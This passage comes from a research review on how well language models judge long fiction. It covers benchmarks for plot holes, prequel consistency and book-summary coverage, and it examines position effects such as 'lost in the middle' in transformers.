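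The researchers then cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled them, which destroyed the plot but left each block readable. The models' accuracy did not change significantly, so the models were very unlikely to be relying on the logic of the plot, such as a murder coming before its investigation. Pink and colleagues traced the ability largely to a single attention head, one of many that work in parallel. The head stores a signal that tracks position in the text and recovers it when the passage appears again. Removing the signal cut accuracy by 10% to 15%, to near chance, and strengthening it in the smaller model raised accuracy by up to 9%.

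A model could use a signal like this to report that Ruth's father burned the will before the solicitor read it, without detecting that this order creates a problem. Correct answers about sequence are therefore weak evidence that a judge follows a plot. Models may still use cause and effect in other tasks, but answering questions about sequence doesn't require it.

### Deciding whether an invented past fits

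A question is harder to answer without using the story when the answer can't appear anywhere in it. In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) had two models invent prequels for 40 characters from 13 books. Each prequel is a short account of something that supposedly happened to the character before the book begins, and the system under test decides whether it is consistent with the book. Four annotators who had read the books several times supplied the correct labels for 795 prequels, taking about ten minutes on each.

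In one prequel, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, goes to Goa and secretly studies an Indian medical text, which forms the basis for his later expertise in poisons. The annotators judged this inconsistent because Faria never shows any such expertise in the novel. No passage says that he lacks it, so a reader has to know what he does throughout the book.

Yu and colleagues report that 88% of the cases need evidence from several parts of the story. They count every case except the 94 in which a single detail contradicts the prequel. The 88% therefore includes all 434 consistent prequels, 164 of which have little to do with the plot. It also includes prequels that clash only with the book's style, such as one in which a general in the largely realistic *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* learns magic that speeds up his marches. A model could reject that prequel after reading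 almost any chapter. The true share must be below 88%, but there is no way to tell by how much.

The researchers scored the systems by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and averaged it over the two labels. Three people who had not worked on the labels scored 81.7 on a sample of 100 prequels. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 65.1 on the full set without any of the book's text. When the researchers gave it 40 excerpts, totaling about 20,000 tokens, its score fell to 60.7, while GPT-4o's rose from 57.8 to 62.9. Excerpts made several models report too many contradictions, often over minor or debatable details.

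None of the models received a whole book. The books average 408,000 tokens, so the excerpts covered about 5% of an average book, and anything else the models knew about it had to come from training. PRELUDE shows that models from 2024 and 2025 were poor at this kind of reasoning with partial evidence, but it doesn't show how well a judge would do if it read the full text in one pass.

Models often label a prequel correctly for the wrong reasons, which is more worrying for anyone who reads a judge's explanations. In a human study, Yu and colleagues checked the reasoning behind the answers of six of the better systems. The systems labelled roughly 63% to 69% of the prequels correctly, but only 43% to 51% of their answers were both correct and soundly reasoned. People labelled 82% correctly, and 79% of their answers were both correct and soundly reasoned. In one prequel, a soldier named Wu Anguo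 gives the warrior Taishi Ci a famous treatise on strategy. This contradicts the novel, which portrays both men as fighters and never as strategists. One model missed this and rejected the prequel because of a local detail. Wu Anguo appears in only one battle, and the model wrongly concluded that he could not have served anywhere else.

### Checking for local shortcuts

Yu and colleagues also tested how well a model could answer questions about long stories from a single passage. They searched for relevant passages using both the question and its answer, then gave GPT-4o either 20 passages or only the best one. On multiple-choice questions from ∞Bench, accuracy was 85% with 20 passages and 84% with one, so those questions barely test integration. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 55.2% on questions about detective novels, and from 73.8% to 57.4% on NoCha's public claims. On PRELUDE it fell from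 59% to 53%, but that drop is hard to interpret because there were only about 100 items and both scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Test designers can also remove such shortcuts in advance. *Narrative World Model* (2026) used a model to write questions about serialised 50-chapter books, then discarded those that a simple search could answer from a single passage. A stronger model then confirmed that each remaining answer depended on at least two chapters. These steps guard against questions that one passage can answer, but a model could still answer some of the remaining questions by collecting facts from different chapters.

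### Finding plot holes in short stories

A prequel at least tells the model which character to think about, whereas a judge of plot has to notice problems unprompted. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, come closer to that situation by asking models whether a story contains a continuity error. If F is the set of statements true in the story and φ is one of them, φ is a continuity error when the other statements imply that it is false:

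F \ {φ} ⟹ ¬φ

Their fuller definition adds the reader's general knowledge to the premises, so Ruth's novel doesn't have to state that nobody can read a will that has burned to ashes.

The researchers made flawed stories from fairy tales, myths and other short stories by human authors. A model split each story into three acts and listed facts that the first act establishes. The researchers kept only facts of moderate importance, because negating a trivial fact would change nothing and negating a central one would make the story absurd. Another model rewrote the story as if one of these facts were false. The researchers then attached the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. In Ruth's novel, this would mean keeping the chapter in which her father burns the will and taking the later chapters from a version in which he never did. A model screened the results, and at least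 three people reviewed each story that passed. The reviewers accepted about 70% of the errors as genuine.

The main set has 414 stories averaging 731 words, half of them with an inserted error. A second set has 200 longer stories of up to 4,000 words, averaging 2,703. The average novel in NoCha is about 36 times as long as the average story in the second set.

Ahuja and colleagues scored models on detection and localisation. Detection is the share of stories that the model correctly classifies as having an error or not. For localisation, the model must also quote the sentences that contain the error and the earlier sentences they contradict, and it gets credit if it includes at least one correct sentence of each kind. It also gets full credit for correctly classifying a story as error-free, so a model that classifies every story as error-free scores about 0.50.

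| System | Detection, short stories | Localisation, short stories | Detection, longer stories | Localisation, longer stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning before answering | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
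| English students | 0.76 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |

On the short stories, the best model did about as well as nine undergraduates studying English, who between them judged a sample of 50. On the longer ones, no model did much better than one that always answers "no error". The apparent top scorer, o1, got its 0.53 mostly by answering "no error", and it located only 12% of the inserted errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking located 46%, but it also reported errors in about 70% of the stories that had none, so a judge like that would mark down sound plots for nonexistent problems.

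The two sets differ in more than length, because the longer stories are all fairy tales. Even within the short set, though, every model the researchers checked tended to do worse as stories got longer, but the correlations were weak.

More reasoning effort mostly didn't help. On the short stories, o1's localisation score stayed at 0.64 or 0.65 from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini fell from 0.52 to 0.47, although it wrote more than five times as much reasoning. On the longer stories, o3-mini's score fell from 0.46 to 0.07 as it began to report errors nearly everywhere. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, and its score on the short stories rose from 0.55 to 0.66 with extended thinking. Ahuja and colleagues observed that reasoning models often settle on a supposed error that isn't one and keep arguing for it. The number of sentence pairs that might conflict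 also grows much faster than the text. At 15 words a sentence, a 2,703-word story has about 16,000 such pairs, and a 98,600-word novel has more than 21 million.

Checking all those pairs mechanically wouldn't solve the problem. The researchers tried a small model that compares two sentences at a time. On the short stories, it reported contradictions in every flawed story but also in nearly all the sound ones, and its localisation score was 0.04. Sentences that conflict in isolation are often compatible in context, as when a character lies. The language models made subtler versions of the same mistake, such as treating a bluff as a continuity error or objecting to magic in a fairy tale. People rarely made this mistake. They mostly overlooked details, missing 36% of the inserted errors, so a judge that misses some plot holes isn't necessarily doing worse than an attentive reader.

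A detector might recognise a flawed story from a local change in the prose, since a model rewrote parts of the flawed stories while the sound ones are entirely human-written. The localisation score limits this problem because it also requires the detector to identify the contradicted sentence in the first act, which the model did not rewrite.

All of these models are now old. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) uses the same yes/no task and reports initial performance only slightly above 50%, but current leading models would probably do considerably better on stories this short.

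Ahuja and colleagues also found that summaries can introduce plot holes. In one fairy tale, a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon seemed to chase the prince while still asleep. The researchers' best detector flagged errors in 31% of the original fairy tales and in at least 45% of each model's summaries. Some of these were surely false alarms, but the rate for the originals provides a baseline. This matters for chunk-based judging because a judge that works from summaries could blame the author for a contradiction that the summariser created.

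### Searching longer stories for contradictions

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built ConStory-Bench, a test with requests for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, roughly a tenth of a novel. Their judge, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, scans each story separately for five kinds of problem: timeline and plot, characters, the rules of the story's world, factual details, and style. It extracts suspicious passages, compares them in pairs, and labels each pair as consistent or contradictory. For every contradiction, it records the two quotations, their positions and an explanation.

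This procedure breaks integration into steps that a model can handle, and it leaves a record that a person can check. But it can only compare what it has extracted. If the burning of the will looks unremarkable during the scan and isn't extracted, the procedure can't pair it with the solicitor's reading. Abandoned subplots, which are also on the list of errors, fit the method badly because there is no second passage to compare with the first.

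To validate the judge, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 deliberate errors. The judge found 550 of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. It found 57% to 63% of the errors in every category except style, where it found 35%. Two professional web novelists found far fewer, on average 14% or 17% (the paper gives both figures). This is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the judge substantially outperforms experts, because they paid the novelists a dollar a story and both finished all 200 in two days. The judge's miss rate is more useful than this comparison. The judge was built to look for specific kinds of contradiction, and it still missed 45% of the errors in texts much shorter than a novel.

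Li and colleagues report that contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through a story, but their averages offer little support for this. Of the seven error types whose average positions they give, only conflicting dates (48.9%) and mismatched numbers (40.6%) fall in that range. Four others average between 34% and 40%, and shifts in narrative viewpoint average 12%. Even an average near the middle would not show clustering, because evenly spread errors would produce the same result.

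The conflicting passages in a geographical contradiction are 31% of the story apart on average, compared with only 4.7% for a viewpoint shift. A judge can therefore usually catch a viewpoint shift without remembering much of the story. But even 31% of a 9,000-word story is about 2,800 words, which is less than one chapter of Ruth's novel.

*When Stories Evolve* (2026) tracked contradictions in stories that models extended over 20 steps. In one group of models, 36.9% of the contradictions appeared after the tenth step, and in another, 56.1% did. A steady error rate would put half of them there, so these figures look more like gradual accumulation than a particular weakness in the middle of a story.

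The positions of detected errors also depend on the detector. If Li and colleagues' judge overlooks more contradictions towards the end of a story, endings will seem more consistent than they are.

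## Whether the middle of a book counts for less

A judge that takes in the opening and ending of a novel better than the middle will score a novel with a weak middle too high. Researchers have measured position effects since 2023, mostly with short, unrelated passages. There is less evidence from novels, and it shows a different pattern.

### The original experiment

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave the effect its name. The models it tested are obsolete, but later studies still use its design. The researchers took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a paragraph of Wikipedia answers. For each question, they gave the model 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages without the answer that a search program rated most relevant to the question. The researchers then moved the passage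 with the answer to different places in the list. The order of the passages has no meaning, so a change in accuracy is an effect of position.

Accuracy was highest when the passage containing the answer came first or last, and lower in between. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, the gap between positions could exceed 20 percentage points. The model answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the right passage, and 56.1% when given no passages and relying on what it had learned in training. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it did worse than with no passages.

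These results came from very small inputs. Twenty passages fitted into GPT-3.5-Turbo's window of about 4,000 tokens, slightly less than one chapter of Ruth's novel. A version of the model with a window four times as large performed almost identically on inputs that both could take, so the larger window didn't help it use the middle.

Liu and colleagues also tried a task that needs no understanding. They gave the models a list of up to 300 pairs of random codes and asked for the partner of one code. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect, but the longer-window GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% when the requested pair was at its worst position in the list. When the researchers put the request before the list as well as after it, every model became nearly perfect. Models of this kind process text in order, so when the request comes only at the end, they have to process each pair without any information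 about which one is needed.

The same trick barely helped with the Wikipedia passages. Accuracy rose slightly when the answer was in the first passage and fell slightly when it was anywhere else. Someone who wants a judge to look for plot holes can easily put that instruction before and after the novel, but this experiment gives little reason to expect the judge to read the novel more evenly.

### Needles, and longer inputs

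Greg Kamradt's needle-in-a-haystack test, also from 2023, gave developers a routine way to check the effect of position. The tester repeats it with a sentence planted at many depths in a long text. A model that succeeds at every depth can find a conspicuous item anywhere in the text.

Because a planted sentence is so easy to spot, researchers also hide answers among similar material. *HELMET* (2024) placed codes and answers to questions at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. The U shape held only partly. Models generally did best with text near the end of the input and struggled with both the middle and the earlier parts. Some, such as Meta's Llama 3, still tended to favour the beginning, but in long inputs models often did better on the middle than on the start, which would make the opening chapters of a novel the weak spot.

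Length probably accounts for some of the difference from the 2023 result. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) note in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* that the severity and shape of the effect vary with the model, the task and the input length. They cite a 2025 study by Veseli and others, which reports that the pattern shifts as an input approaches the limit of the model's window. A novel of 120,000 tokens nearly fills a 128,000-token window but takes up only about an eighth of a million-token one. Two equally able models with different window sizes could therefore show different position effects on the same book.

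### Why a transformer might favour the edges

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers that use attention. Most of these models use causal masking, so a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The first word of a novel can therefore affect how the model processes every later word, while the last word can affect only its own processing.

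The effect builds up from layer to layer. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculates it for a simplified transformer in which every token draws equally on itself and every token before it. For a text of four tokens, the table shows each token's share of influence on the last position, from which the model predicts the next word.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
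| One layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers with residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

One layer gives all four tokens equal weight in the last position. But after that layer, token 1 makes up all of the first position, half of the second, a third of the third, and a quarter of the fourth. When the second layer averages the four positions, token 1 gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or 52%, of the weight. Token 4 is present only in the last position, so it gets (1/4)/4, or 6%.

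Residual connections have the opposite effect, increasing the last token's influence. Each layer in a real transformer adds its result to what was already at each position instead of replacing it, so the last token's own information is carried through every layer. The bottom row of the table assumes that each layer carries over half of what was at each position. Under that assumption, the last token has the most influence, followed by the first, and the two in between have the least.

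For a long text, Chowdhury derives a formula. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and let H be the number of layers. Without residual connections, the influence at x is

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

For H = 1, this is the same everywhere. For any larger H, it grows without limit towards the start of the text and falls to zero at the end. Residual connections add a spike of size (1 − α)^H at the last token, where α is the share of each layer's output that comes from attention. In a model with 24 layers, the spike would be less than a ten-millionth of the total if α were one half, but 29% if α were 5%.

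Real models don't have one fixed α, and Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measure it layer by layer in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. Their theory replaces the assumption of equal attention with a weaker one, that later tokens on average draw on later parts of the text than earlier tokens do. This was very nearly true in the models they checked. They prove from this that causal masking shifts influence towards the start with every added layer, and that stronger residual connections shift it towards the end. Position encodings, which mark where tokens are, also shift it towards the end if they favour nearby tokens. Whether the three effects combine to produce a U depends on their relative strength.

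Herasimchyk and colleagues then compared their predictions with ten trained models. They measured influence by how strongly a model's next-word prediction responds to a tiny change in each input token. Their predictions were on average 0.09 away from the measured curves, on a scale from 0 (identical curves) to 1. An earlier theory without residual connections was 0.62 away, because it wrongly put nearly all the influence on the first token. Assuming an α of one half in every layer gave a distance of 0.60.

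The two papers differ over how much position encodings matter. Chowdhury measured a 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, before any training and found the U shape both with the usual position encoding and without it. So position encodings aren't necessary for the U shape, though they can increase the influence of recent text.

In an older study, Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, which reads its input without causal masking. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points across positions when the input was no longer than those it had been trained on, which supports a role for masking. On longer inputs, this model was also less accurate with information in the middle, which suggests that masking isn't the whole cause.

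None of this theory directly predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, as both papers acknowledge. Herasimchyk and colleagues mostly used texts of 256 tokens, less than a page of a novel, and neither paper went beyond 2,048. Rahimi and colleagues took most of their measurements on windows of ten words. They found that the advantage of recent words grew from layer to layer, while that of early words was slight and faded. The profiles barely changed when the researchers scrambled the words, so the profiles reflect the model rather than the text. But some of this preference for recent text is to be expected, because predicting the next word depends mostly on the last few words.

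### Whether training can remove the effect

Ordinary training seems to leave the U-shaped pattern of influence in place. Chowdhury compared the untrained Qwen2-0.5B with the finished model on 200 texts of 2,048 tokens. The most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one before training, and about 1,000 times afterwards. Training also added sharp local peaks in influence. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the trained model became especially sensitive at the joins. Chowdhury argues that the middle also receives a weaker learning signal, which would make the imbalance hard to unlearn. The paper leaves open whether training aimed at the middle could overcome it.

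There was already evidence that training could reduce the loss of accuracy in the middle. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on questions that each required one or more segments of roughly 128 tokens within inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The training was meant to teach the model that any position may hold something important, and it largely overcame the loss in the middle on tests with documents, code and structured data. After Pham and colleagues' training on claims about books, there was likewise no strong sign of lower accuracy in the middle.

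These findings are compatible. Chowdhury's curves show how much a position matters on average, when nothing directs the model to it. A trained model can still retrieve a passage that would otherwise have had almost no influence if the prompt gives attention something to match, as a question about the will does, but a request to rate the plot provides much less to match.

### The experiment on recent models

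In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026; not the ConStory-Bench team) reran the 2023 experiment on eight models. They used 20 documents, put the one with the answer in five different places, and asked 500 questions in each of four languages. They measured the gap in performance between each model's best and worst positions.

In English, the gap was 2.1 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for the older DeepSeek-V3.2. Alibaba's Qwen3 models had gaps of 2.3 to 3.5 points, except for the smallest, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a gap of 6.8. The effect was somewhat larger in other languages. Both DeepSeek models had gaps of just over 6 points in Arabic, and the smallest Qwen3 model reached 9.8 in Spanish. GPT-5.2 stayed below 3 points in every language.

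Li and colleagues report that most of the models still do best when the answer is at the beginning or end, so the U-shaped pattern remains. But a gap of 2.1 points between the best and worst of five positions is about ten questions out of 500. Chance alone would produce some gap, since the difference between best and worst can't be negative. For the large models in English, the effect is too small to matter much and may be partly noise.

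It shrank further when the DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering. The researchers examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with this reasoning than without it. In about two-thirds of them, the reasoning had helped the model compare documents that disagreed or pick out the most relevant one. A judge that reasons before scoring might benefit in the same way, if it uses the reasoning to go back to the text.

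The rerun was easier in one respect, because Li and colleagues filled the other 19 places with random documents, whereas Liu and colleagues had chosen passages that closely matched the question. That change may explain some of the improvement since 2023. Twenty documents are also far less text than a novel.

Developers could provide results for newer models and longer inputs, but few publish them prominently. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the material that four Chinese developers had released with their flagship models by May 2026. All four main results tables included coding tests, but none included a needle test or any of six other long-context tests. One of the developers, Zhipu, reported needle results, but for a small stand-in model it had used to choose a design.

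### Maths problems buried in filler

Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with much less reassuring results. They placed a school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of a long prompt and filled the rest with one of three kinds of text: other maths problems with worked solutions, other problems without answers, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle of a prompt of about 64,000 tokens.

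| Model | Solved problems as filler | Unanswered problems as filler | Unrelated prose as filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −54 | not tested |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −50 | not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −34 | not tested |
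| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −18 | not tested |

The last four models are newer releases from the developers of the four models listed just above them. They do better among solved problems, but all of them still lose a lot of accuracy among unanswered ones. Each figure is based on only 50 problems, so small differences mean nothing, and even larger ones can change with the sample. When the researchers repeated the DeepSeek-V3.2 test among unanswered problems with another sample, the model's accuracy in the middle was 90% instead of 76%.

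The models could still do the maths in a control at 8,000 tokens, where the researchers left the problem in the middle and added a second copy at the end. All nine models recovered to within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. Putting both copies in the middle helped less reliably: MiMo-v2-Flash rose from 22% to 70%, but Qwen 2.5-7B stayed at 4%. The researchers retested four models at 64,000 tokens with the second copy at the end. Two recovered fully, and the other two fell 10 and 12 points short.

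When the target problem was in the middle, 76% of the first five models' errors matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% when the target was at the end. This suggests that the models were often solving the wrong problem. A model can identify the target by its position when it comes last, but not when it is in the middle. The experiment therefore mixes two difficulties, using text in the middle and knowing which text contains the task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two.

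This applies only partly to a judge of novels. The user can always put the scoring request at the end, and the control is a good argument for doing so, but the evidence can be anywhere in the novel. The column for unrelated prose is the closest to a needle test, and three of the five models showed almost no loss there at any length. But the passages around a scene in a novel are related to it, and the other two columns show how much similar surrounding text can reduce performance. The experiment also never put the problem at the start, so it can't show whether the curve is U-shaped.

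### What happens in novels

Position is harder to study in a novel because shuffling the chapters changes the story. Researchers can instead ask questions about many parts of many books and sort them by where the evidence lies. *NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) does this with 2,305 questions about 89 English-language novels, which average more than 200,000 tokens. The question writers, mostly university students of English, had read the books and recorded the passages that supported each answer. The position analysis covers four models from 2023 and early 2024, so its scores are out of date. Each model got the text of the novel followed by all the questions about it, and answered in a few words.

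| Model | Correct, evidence in the first 100,000 tokens | Correct, evidence after that |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 62.0% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4 | 53.6% | 32.0% |
| InternLM2 20B | 37.7% | 21.1% |
| InternLM2 7B | 37.7% | 18.2% |

In novels of more than 100,000 tokens, accuracy generally declined towards the end. If it had followed a U shape, it would have risen in the closing chapters, which came immediately before the questions. In shorter novels, of 65,000 to 100,000 tokens, accuracy dipped in the middle for GPT-4 and both InternLM2 models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too few very long texts in training.

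Part of the decline has a simpler explanation, which is that the researchers cut off the end of any novel that was too long for a model. Of the 888 pieces of evidence beyond 100,000 tokens, 649 were also beyond 130,000, outside GPT-4's window. GPT-4 therefore received just over a quarter of the late evidence, while the other three models, which had larger windows, received about three-quarters.

Without any text, GPT-4 answered 34.3% of the questions correctly from memory and Claude 2.1 answered 22.4%. If each model had answered at that rate when the evidence had been cut, and at its usual rate for early evidence when it hadn't, GPT-4 would have scored about 40% on late evidence and Claude 2.1 about 52%. They actually scored 32.0% and 30.6%. By this rough estimate, the cuts could account for around two-thirds of GPT-4's decline but only a third of Claude's.

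The rest may not be a position effect either. Only long novels have evidence beyond 100,000 tokens, so the second column of the table leaves out the shorter books. The columns may also differ in the types of question they cover. A fifth of the questions in the set ask how many times something happens, such as how often one character kisses another, and GPT-4 got only 21% of these right. Such questions need evidence from all over a book, and a long book has more places where a model can miss it.

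Newer models may not have this problem. In Du and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy held steady in books approaching a million tokens, though they sorted their results by the length of the book rather than by the position of the evidence. NovelQA's most lasting practical lesson is to check that the whole book reaches the model. If a program silently cuts off the end of a long book, the model judges the book without its ending, and the scores may still look normal.

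### Why connected prose may behave differently

In the document experiments, the answer appears only once, whereas a novel often repeats information. Later chapters mention earlier events, characters remind each other of what happened, and names keep their associations throughout the book. Information from the middle therefore often appears again near the end, which is something like adding a second copy of the maths problem. A model should be less likely to miss information from the middle of a novel than from the middle of a pile of documents.

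That protection fails for the faults a judge of plot needs it to catch, because later chapters don't mention what was dropped. Nobody in Ruth's novel mentions the burning of the will again, and the same is true of a forgotten promise or an abandoned subplot. To catch faults like these, the model has to rely on the original passage, wherever it is in the book.

Repetition also makes a single scene harder to distinguish. If a user asks what Ruth said to the solicitor in chapter 20, the model has to tell that scene from every other conversation between the two. In the maths experiment, losses were small among unrelated prose and large among similar problems, and a novel consists almost entirely of similar material. So the position effect could be smaller than in the document tests for events that the story keeps returning to, and larger for a single scene among many like it. No experiment has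 yet compared these two cases directly.

A scene's position in a story is also related to its content. A quarter of NovelQA's evidence lies in the first tenth of the books, because that is where authors introduce people and places. Questions about an introduction are probably easier for any model than questions about a complication in chapter 15. A fairer test would leave the novel intact and put 60,000 tokens of unrelated text before or after it. This would shift every scene's position in the input without changing the story, so any difference in accuracy between the two versions would be a position effect.

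### From retrieval to scores

If a model retrieves some parts of a book less reliably than others, that limits how well it can judge the whole book. A model that can't recover what happens in chapter 15 when asked can hardly reflect those events in its score, although the chapter's style or mood could still affect the score. The document tests suggest that this limit is mild for large current models.

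Even a noticeable dip in the middle would distort scores only moderately. Suppose a judge detects 90% of the faults near the beginning and end of a novel and 80% of those in the middle. It will detect about seven of nine faults if they are all in the middle, and about eight if they are all near the beginning or end, so the first novel gains an advantage of about one fault. When faults are spread evenly, every book gains about equally and the ranking hardly changes. The distortion matters most when a user wants to know whether the middle drags, because the answer then depends entirely on the part where the judge misses the largest share of faults.

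Even if a model could retrieve information equally well from every part of a book, that wouldn't show that its score draws on the whole book, because a scoring request doesn't point to any passage. The theory of default influence is closer to this situation, and it predicts that the middle has the least influence. But the theory describes next-word prediction in texts of a page or two, and nobody has shown that it applies to scoring a novel. It gives us a reason to test whether judges underweight the middle, but isn't evidence that they do.

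Chunk-based judging avoids long inputs, but it doesn't settle how much each chapter should count. Averaging the chapter scores, as Yang and Jin did in one of their methods, gives every chapter the same weight, which readers may not do. A bad ending can spoil a novel more than a dull middle chapter would, so a judge that weights chapters unequally isn't necessarily wrong. To show that a judge neglects the middle, a tester would have to put the same flaw at several depths, ask readers how much it harms the book each time, and find that the judge penalizes the flaw less in the middle but readers don't.

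## Whether summaries and summary checks cover the whole book

A request to summarise Ruth's novel, like a request to score it, names no passage, so the model has to decide which of the thirty chapters matter. Its summary shows which parts of the book it chose to report. Asking another model to check that summary against the book tests whether the second model can use the full text to catch mistakes.

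### True statements and missing ones

Suppose a summary of Ruth's novel contains ten true sentences, all about the first three and last three chapters. It is perfectly faithful, but the model could have written it without ever receiving the other 24 chapters. Coverage is the measure that would expose this. It starts from the book and asks how much of the important content the summary reports:

faithfulness = supported statements in the summary / all statements in the summary

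coverage = important facts that the summary reports / all important facts in the book

Omissions and emphasis are therefore better evidence of which parts of a book a model uses than faithfulness is. But every summary leaves out most of the book, and some chapters deserve more space than others, so a gap means little unless we know what a good human reader would have included. The model might also have been able to describe the missing chapter if asked.

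A third measure, BooookScore, assesses neither of these. Chang and colleagues introduced it to rate the coherence of book-length summaries, or how well the parts of a summary fit together. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) points out that rating coherence requires only the summary, not the book. A smooth account of Ruth's six outer chapters could score highly, so a high score is no evidence of coverage.

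### What readers found in summaries of new books

Kim and colleagues recruited 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 recent books, all but one of them fiction. For each book, a reader spent about 11 hours judging five summaries, each by a different model. All five models are now obsolete, so the scores are out of date, but few studies have asked people who know the books to judge summaries of them.

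Each model summarised a book in pieces and then merged the results in pairs. The pieces were 2,048 tokens long for three of the models, up to 100,000 for GPT-4 Turbo and up to 180,000 for Claude 3 Opus, so Claude usually received an entire book at once. GPT-4 then broke the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers labelled each one as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They also commented on each summary as a whole.

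| Model (2024) | Piece size in tokens | Faithful claims | Summaries criticised for omissions | Summaries missing key events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 52.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 80.8% | 57.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 84.6% | 65.4% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 65.4% | 38.5% |

The models rank differently on faithfulness and coverage. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were almost equally faithful, but readers complained of omissions in 17 of GPT-4's 26 summaries and 21 of GPT-4 Turbo's. Mixtral, a downloadable model from the French company Mistral, was the least faithful of the five but matched GPT-4 on omissions. Length probably explains part of this, because Mixtral's and GPT-4's summaries made the most claims. Claude 3 Opus did best on both measures, but readers still found something important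 missing from half of its summaries. One reader complained that a summary didn't mention that two characters were the same person. The true omission rates may be higher, because readers mentioned omissions in general comments rather than working through a checklist.

The researchers also sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by subject. The largest group, 38.6%, misdescribed a character, a relationship or some other state of affairs, and 31.5% got an event wrong. Another 11.2% concerned causes and motives, 11.2% were broad statements about the book's themes or structure, and the rest concerned characters' thoughts. One model, for example, wrote of Rebecca Ross's *Divine Rivals* that Roman Kitt's father was pressing him to join the family business. According to the reader, the father bribes people to get Roman his dream job. Half of the unfaithful claims took more than one step of reasoning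 to refute. A judge that made the same kinds of error while scoring would identify the characters and the rough plot correctly but get the characters' relationships wrong.

### Too much about the ending

Readers said that at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's dwelt on the end of the book at the expense of the beginning. These two models received very long pieces of text, so Kim and colleagues suspect a weakness in handling long inputs. But the percentages together amount to only about seven summaries, and the researchers quote similar complaints about one GPT-4 summary and one Mixtral summary, both assembled from short pieces. One reader who complained about a Claude summary also noted that it was the only one so far to mention the final chapter, so what that reader saw as over-emphasis was also better coverage of the ending.

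Part of the problem came from acknowledgements, author biographies and other back matter that the researchers had left in the files. For every model except Claude, this material affected between 19% and 35% of the summaries. GPT-4 Turbo added a parallel plot about an Instagram influencer and a TikTok creator to its summary of one fantasy novel, apparently because the last pages listed the author's social media accounts. Deleting these pages before a judge scores a novel would prevent such errors.

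A good ending may deserve extra space in a summary, so judging whether models overemphasise endings requires a human standard. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compares model summaries of 150 public-domain novels with the plot summaries on Wikipedia. The researchers had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarise the novels, then matched every sentence of every summary to the chapters it describes. They used the share of sentences about a chapter to measure how important the writer considered it. The models put more emphasis on the ends of the novels than the Wikipedia editors did.

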